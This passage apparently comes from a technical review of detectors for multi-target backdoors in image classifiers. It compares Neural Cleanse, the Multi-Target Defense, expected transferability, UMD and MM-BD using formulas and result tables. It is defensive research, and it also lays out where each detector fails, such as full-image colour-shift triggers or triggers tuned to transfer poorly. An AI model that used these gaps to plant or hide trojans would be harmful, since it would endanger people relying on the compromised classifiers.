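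These networks contain no multi-target trojans, so the table supports only half of the argument. The extended version of *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* directly compares trojans that use distinct triggers with source-dependent ones, using One-to-N as the distinct-trigger attack and IBD-PSC as the only defence. After the defence, One-to-N succeeded less than 40% of the time with two, five, eight and ten targets. The source-dependent trojan's success rate was below 40% only with two targets and reached 72.5% with ten.

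The direction of this result makes sense, because each trigger in a multi-target trojan still sends every image that carries it to one class. But an attacker could still use a trojan with a success rate approaching 40%. The comparison also omits One-to-N's success rates before the defence, and the attack's triggers were already fairly weak when Hou and colleagues rebuilt it.

*STRIP* describes a trigger that turned seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" but had much less effect on the others, and concludes that a defender without examples of triggered images would probably miss it. The paper's filter caught ten distinct triggers, each with a different target.

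The repair table in Li and colleagues' paper contradicts this argument. All five methods left a higher attack success rate with random targets than with source-dependent ones, even after allowing for the source-dependent networks' lower starting rate. Both kinds of network had ten triggers to remove.

The results may disagree because the defenders had different access. IBD-PSC with unlearning uses the poisoned training data and can identify triggered examples one by one, which suits triggers that each dominate their own images. The methods in Li and colleagues' table were given only the finished network and 500 clean images, so they had to find every rule without any triggered examples. A company that trained its own classifier on poisoned data may therefore find the multi-target trojan easier to remove, while one that downloaded a finished model may find it harder.

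## Detectors that test every class separately

In the multi-target tests of Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse recovered every trigger but failed to flag the targets when it compared the classes with each other. A detector can keep the trigger search but test each class separately against the same fixed threshold. For example, if a patch found on one stop sign also turns other signs into "yield", then "yield" is probably a target, regardless of how many other classes have triggers.

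A carmaker may want such a detector to do up to three things. The easiest is to decide whether the classifier contains a trojan, which is enough to reject it. The second is to name every target label ("speed limit", "yield" and "no entry"), which also shows which answers to distrust. The hardest is to recover every trigger (the square, the triangle and the stripes), which the carmaker needs to retrain the network against them. A detector that finds only the triangle completes only the first task.

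### Trying a recovered patch on other images

Harikumar and colleagues designed the Multi-Target Defense to detect the randomly coloured patches that Neural Cleanse had missed. The defender splits a set of clean images in two, using one part to search for triggers and the other to test them.

The search takes a single image and looks for a change, confined to the pixels inside a square mask, that makes the network assign it a chosen label. It does this for every class except the image's own, so one image yields nine candidate triggers in a ten-class network and 1,282 in the face network. Neural Cleanse instead looks for one change that works on many images at once.

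The defender then adds each candidate to all the held-out images and counts the predicted classes. If $p_i$ is the share of images that receive label $i$, the candidate's score is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{C}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The STRIP filter also uses entropy, but it averages the network's uncertainty over separate predictions. The Multi-Target Defense measures how far the predictions for different images agree. Suppose 96 of 100 signs with a candidate patch become "yield" and the other four receive four different labels. The entropy is then 0.32 bits. A patch that has no effect on a balanced set of traffic signs leaves the labels spread over all 43 classes, which gives about 5.4 bits.

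The detector flags a class if any of that class's candidates scores below the threshold, and it flags the network if it flags any class. It requires only one low-scoring candidate per class because, for some images, the search finds a change specific to that image instead of the trigger.

### The threshold

The threshold is the highest entropy that a working trigger can produce. Suppose the trigger fails on a share $\delta$ of the images. The target class then receives a share of $1-\delta$, and the entropy is highest if the failures spread evenly over the other $C-1$ classes. This gives

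$$H_{\max}=-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)-\delta\log_2\!\left(\frac{\delta}{C-1}\right)$$

Harikumar and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1. With ten classes, the first term is 0.14 and the second is 0.65, so the threshold is 0.79 bits. The threshold rises to 1.01 bits with 43 classes and to 1.50 with 1,283, because the failures can spread over more labels.

The formula guarantees that a recovered trigger with a success rate of at least 90% will score no higher than the threshold, but a patch that scores below the threshold isn't necessarily a trigger. A patch that sends half of the images to one class and half to another has an entropy of one bit. The detector would ignore this patch in a ten-class network but flag it in the traffic-sign and face networks, even though its success rate for either class is only 50%. The detector therefore flags less reliable patches when a network has many classes.

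### Perfect scores for networks, weaker ones for classes

The Multi-Target Defense flagged all eight trojaned networks and none of the four clean ones. Its F1 score for trojan detection was 1.0 on all four datasets, compared with 0.0 for Neural Cleanse. But the sample is small, and a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean networks would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

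The detector was much less reliable at identifying the targets. The last column of the table gives the score a defender would get by flagging every class without running any test.

| Dataset | Classes with a trigger | F1, 4×4 patches | F1, 8×8 patches | F1 from flagging every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB | 30 of 43 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
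| YouTube Faces | 384 of 1,283 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On CIFAR-10 the detector named all seven targets without a false alarm. On traffic signs and faces it did no better than flagging everything.

The MNIST scores are also less certain than they look. Harikumar and colleagues say they used $\delta=0.1$ throughout, but when they tested different values of $\delta$, 0.1 gave scores of only 0.82 and 0.93 on MNIST. The higher scores in the main results match a stricter threshold of $\delta=0.01$. On traffic signs, that threshold reduced the F1 score to 0.28 for 4×4 patches and 0.56 for 8×8 patches, so no single setting worked well on every dataset.

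Harikumar and colleagues blame the false alarms on shortcuts that similar classes share. The detector flagged no classes in the clean networks, which suggests that the trojan is responsible in some way.

The detector's rules may add to the false alarms. The published algorithm checks only that most images receive the same label, not that this label is the class under test. Suppose a search for "20 km/h" produces a patch that makes the network classify one sign as "20 km/h" but most other signs as "30 km/h". The entropy is low, so the detector flags "20 km/h". Also checking that the label matches the class under test would be easy and might remove some of the false alarms, but neither version of the paper reports trying it.

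Harikumar and colleagues report no score for how well the detector recovers triggers. They show examples from CIFAR-10 in which the candidates for a target class contain patterns that resemble the planted patch, while those for a clean class do not. Searching from many separate images could in principle find several triggers for the same target, which a single Neural Cleanse search cannot do. The experiments could not test this because every target in these networks had only one trigger.

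### The mask and what it would miss

The first version of the detector depends on the mask. Removing it lowered the F1 score on the CIFAR-10 network with 8×8 patches from 1.0 to 0.0, both for flagging the network and for identifying its targets. A search allowed to alter every pixel can probably change one image's label with faint adjustments across the whole picture, but these rarely work on other images. The mask forces the search to find a change more like a sticker.

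Harikumar and colleagues describe the limit as a quarter of the image, but their formula makes the mask a quarter of the image's height and width, or one sixteenth of its area. On a 32×32 image this is 8×8 pixels, the size of the largest patches in the tests. The researchers acknowledge that the search might find only part of a larger trigger.

The mask's position matters less for these patches because they work anywhere in the image. A trigger with a fixed position is harder to find. When the team tested a single-target network with such a trigger, the detector correctly flagged only the target class, but they had assumed the defender knew the trigger's position. For an unknown position, they suggest repeating the search with the mask in nine places.

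The search can choose any colours and any outline inside the mask, so a yellow square and a red triangle should be equally easy to find if they fit. A line two pixels high and 32 pixels wide does not fit, since an 8×8 mask covers only a quarter of it. Full-image triggers are harder to find, because a patch cannot reproduce a photo filter, a warp or a slight colour shift across the whole picture. Stripes are a borderline case, because a small patch can hold a few strong stripes with the right spacing, which might be enough to activate the rule.

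If a network responded to both sticker and colour-shift triggers, the detector could still reject it after finding one sticker. But the list of targets would be incomplete, and retraining on the recovered stickers could leave the colour-shift triggers working.

### What the later manuscript changed

*Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, the later manuscript, reports the same F1 scores for the Multi-Target Defense and adds a comparison with STS, an earlier detector from Harikumar's group. STS scored 0.8 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on the other two datasets. A detector that flags all three networks for a dataset, including the clean one, would score 0.8. STS can identify only one target per network.

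The main technical change is an alternative to the small mask, in which the search may alter the whole image but is penalised for each change, much as in Neural Cleanse. The manuscript applies this to a CIFAR-10 network with triggers 16 pixels long and one pixel wide, and concludes that the detector can handle triggers of various shapes. The defender no longer has to guess a trigger's size, but must choose the strength of the penalty. A line of 16 pixels is still a small patch, so the experiment provides little evidence about colour shifts or filters.

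The manuscript also considers an attacker who knows about the test and tries to plant a trigger that works on only some images. To simulate this, the researchers trained a trigger on darkened stop signs and tried it on bright ones, where it still succeeded 78% of the time on average. They argue that a recovered trigger would therefore transfer to most held-out images, but they do not report running the detector on this network.

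Under the detector's formula, a 78% transfer rate might be too low for the detector to flag the class. If the other 22% of images spread evenly over the remaining 42 traffic-sign classes, the entropy is 1.95 bits, above the threshold of 1.01. If they all kept the label "stop", the entropy would be 0.76 bits and the detector would flag the class. The outcome depends on which images the defender holds out. Raising $\delta$ to 0.2 would make the test more lenient, but at that setting the class-level score on traffic signs equals the score from flagging every class.

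In a ten-class network, two triggers that the network confuses could also escape, as they could with the STRIP filter.

### Expected transferability

Xiang and colleagues proposed another test of this kind in the paper whose two-class experiments showed that no single cut-off for trigger size works everywhere. It also starts from changes that work on single images, but it measures how often, on average, they work on other images instead of looking for one that transfers well.

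For a two-class network, the defender takes a clean image from one class and searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign it to the other. The defender then applies this change to the other clean images of the same class and notes which ones also switch. An image may have several changes of nearly the smallest size, so the search restarts from random points until four rounds in a row add no new images to those that switch. The average share of images that switch is the expected transferability. If it exceeds one half, the detector names the other class as a target.

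The cut-off of one half comes from a short argument about pairs of images. Pick two clean images of the same class at random. Let $m$ be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and let $n$ be the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. The expected transferability is therefore

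$$m+\frac{1-m-n}{2}=\frac12+\frac{m-n}{2}$$

In a clean network, two photographs usually need different changes. If $m$ is 5% and $n$ is 85%, the result is 0.10. In a trojaned network the trigger works on both, so $m$ might be 80% and $n$ 10%, which gives 0.85. The threshold depends only on which of the two outcomes is more common, so it doesn't need to be adjusted for image size.

The argument relies on $n$ being large in clean networks, which has been observed in classifiers but is not mathematically guaranteed. Xiang and colleagues checked it on 50 pairs of images in each of six clean networks. For most pairs, the smallest change that worked on both images was larger than the change either image needed alone.

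Expected transferability, which tests each class separately, was tested on 170 two-class networks that each had two triggers, one for each class. Comparing the classes cannot work on these networks because every class is a target. Expected transferability identified both targets in 163 of the 170. When it missed one, a common reason was that the search had failed to recover the trigger's main features.

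However, the team knew which kind of trigger each network contained and chose the matching search, either for faint patterns added to the image or for patches. A defender without this knowledge would have to run both searches and accept the false alarms of both. On 145 clean networks, the search for faint patterns produced no false alarms and the search for patches produced 14, or about 10%.

With more than two classes, the defender tests each class in turn and treats all the others as one class. Xiang and colleagues tried this on groups of five CIFAR-10 classes, using faint patterns as triggers. They compared it with an older detector that looks for unusually small triggers, both in its original form and with Neural Cleanse's median-based index. The table shows how many of ten networks each method judged correctly.

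| Detector | One trigger | Two triggers | No trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trigger size, original form | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Trigger size, median-based index | 6 | 2 | 7 |

Adding a second trigger made the older detector fail in all ten cases, while expected transferability made no mistakes. The team chose the targets at random, so some pairs of triggers may have shared a target, but that cannot explain all ten failures.

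These scores cover only the decision about whether a network is trojaned. The same is true of a smaller test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. In that test, every network with one, two or three triggers had at least one class above the threshold, with top scores between 0.65 and 0.99, while the clean networks scored at most 0.27. Only the highest class score for each network was published, so the results do not show whether the detector found the second and third targets.

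Expected transferability needs few clean images. The two-class tests used 20 per class, and five per class still gave fairly good results. With two per class, the detector caught about 80% of the trojaned CIFAR-10 networks that had faint triggers, with false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean networks. On handwritten digits, the team replaced the clean images with ones synthesised from the network itself, and the detector missed only one target. It is an open question whether this would work with photographs. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle for a network that recognises 1,283 faces, since the upper limit on computation grows with the cube of the number of classes.

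### UMD and triggers whose target depends on the true class

Both tests would fail on a source-dependent trojan. If a trigger moves each of the ten digits up by one, the predictions stay evenly spread over all ten classes, so the entropy is 3.3 bits, the maximum. A change that turns 3 into 4 works on other images of 3 but not on images of 7, so it transfers to only about one in nine of the images the detector pools.

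*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) solves this by testing pairs of classes. The detector searches for a trigger for every pair of true class and target class, then measures whether the trigger for one pair also works for another. In the traffic-sign example, the yellow square turns "stop" into "yield" and "yield" into "speed limit". If the detector recovers the square from the first pair and pastes it on yield signs, the network labels them "speed limit", which links the two pairs.

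A clustering step then looks for a group of pairs whose triggers work well on the other pairs in the group and badly on pairs outside it. No true class may appear twice in the group, since one trigger cannot send the same class to two targets. The search always returns some group, even in a clean network, so UMD decides whether the group is suspicious by comparing the typical trigger size inside it with the sizes for all the other pairs.

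UMD therefore brings back the comparison between classes, but with two improvements on Neural Cleanse. It leaves the suspicious pairs out when it works out what is normal, and its threshold rises with the number of pairs. For a required confidence of 95% and $N$ other pairs, the threshold is

$$\theta=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.95^{1/N}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the group contains one pair for each class, the threshold is about 3.2 with ten classes and 4.0 with 43, whereas Neural Cleanse always uses 2.

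The next table gives some of the results as percentages. Each trojaned network had a single trigger, either a patch or a large faint X. "All classes" means every true class had its own target. The last column covers only networks that UMD detected. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Clean networks passed | One target detected | All classes detected | All classes detected by Neural Cleanse | Pairs named, all classes |
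|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 30 | 98 |
| GTSRB | 90 | 95 | 100 | 35 | 86 |
| Imagenette | 80 | 90 | 100 | 15 | 65 |

Each detection rate comes from 20 trojaned networks, except the Imagenette rates for networks with all classes as targets, which come from ten. UMD is much better than Neural Cleanse at detecting these networks. On Imagenette, it flagged every network in which all classes were targets but missed about a third of the pairs, so here too a network-level score is a poor measure of how well the detector identifies targets.

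It is less clear how UMD would cope with several triggers that each have their own target. *UMD* states that a simple extension detects such networks easily, but the basic version has an obvious weakness. With ten classes and seven targets, the nine pairs that lead to "yield" would form a natural group because they share a trigger. The other 81 pairs are supposed to show what is normal, but 54 of them lead to the other six targets, so they would also have small triggers. The extension would have to remove one group after another, or avoid the comparison in some other way.

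UMD was among the detectors that did poorly in Li and colleagues' tests when the triggers had no shared target. Its failure on source-dependent trojans is surprising because it was designed to detect them. It probably failed because Li and colleagues' triggers included filters and warps, while UMD's published tests used patches and faint patterns that suited its search. Li and colleagues did not test the Multi-Target Defense or expected transferability, so those two methods lack a comparable independent test.

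### Detection without recovering a trigger

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) tests for trojans without searching for a trigger, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger's form. It uses the scores that a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities. For each class, it starts from random inputs and changes them to make that class's score exceed the next highest by as much as possible. The largest gap it finds is the class's maximum margin.

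The inputs do not have to look like photographs, so the defender needs no clean images. Training on a reliable trigger tends to leave the target class with an unusually large margin, whether the trigger is a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. In the earlier example, a triangle added 15 to the score for "yield". A search that can use any pixels may find inputs that activate the same units even more strongly.

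MM-BD then looks for a class whose margin is unusually large compared with the others. Several targets can make this comparison fail, as they do in Neural Cleanse. The basic attack that MM-BD addresses has one target, and the detector can handle inputs from any number of true classes being misclassified as that target. This fits its results in the tests of Li and colleagues, where it did well only when the triggers shared a target.

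The method does not return a trigger, so a defender cannot use it to retrain the network on triggered images. The same paper proposes a different repair, which caps how strongly each neuron can respond. A few clean images are used to choose caps that preserve ordinary accuracy. The repair came second in a trojan-removal competition.

Combining these detectors would not give a complete defence. The Multi-Target Defense can handle many targets, but it is designed for small patches. MM-BD assumes there are few targets, though it works with any kind of trigger. A network with a different colour shift for each of seven classes would be difficult for both. Expected transferability might do better, because it tests each class separately and can use any search method, but that method would have to reproduce a colour shift.

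### Evidence from the TrojAI programme

The teams that invented the detectors ran most of the tests above. TrojAI, the US research programme, ran competitive rounds in which several teams tried to detect trojans in models they had not built. It concentrated on inspecting models after training.

Reese and colleagues divide the programme's main detectors into trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion is arguably more successful but takes a lot of computation. Weight analysis is fast and looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any inputs through it. It worked best on smaller models when the defender had a reference set of other models to learn from. On large, complex models, the traces of a trojan became too faint to stand out.

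Weight analysis doesn't search for triggers one class at a time, so several targets need not defeat it as they defeat Neural Cleanse. More triggers might even leave more traces in the weights. But a detector that learns from reference models may miss arrangements of triggers and targets that those models don't contain. In *UMD*'s experiments, for example, MNTD, which learns from how reference models respond to inputs, detected 45% of the CIFAR-10 networks with one target but none of those in which every class had its own target.

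The programme's ranking of the two approaches is therefore only indirect evidence about multi-target trojans. According to Edraki and colleagues, the trojans in its early collections sent images to a single target class. Success on such models does not show that a detector could identify several targets, let alone recover a trigger for each.

Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop "natural" trojans when they learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. They complicate any test based on transfer, because a patch that works on many images shows that the network has a weakness but doesn't show that somebody planted it. A carmaker may have good reason to reject the classifier in either case, but identifying an attacker's targets requires knowing whether the weakness was planted, which neither low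 entropy nor a high transfer rate can show.
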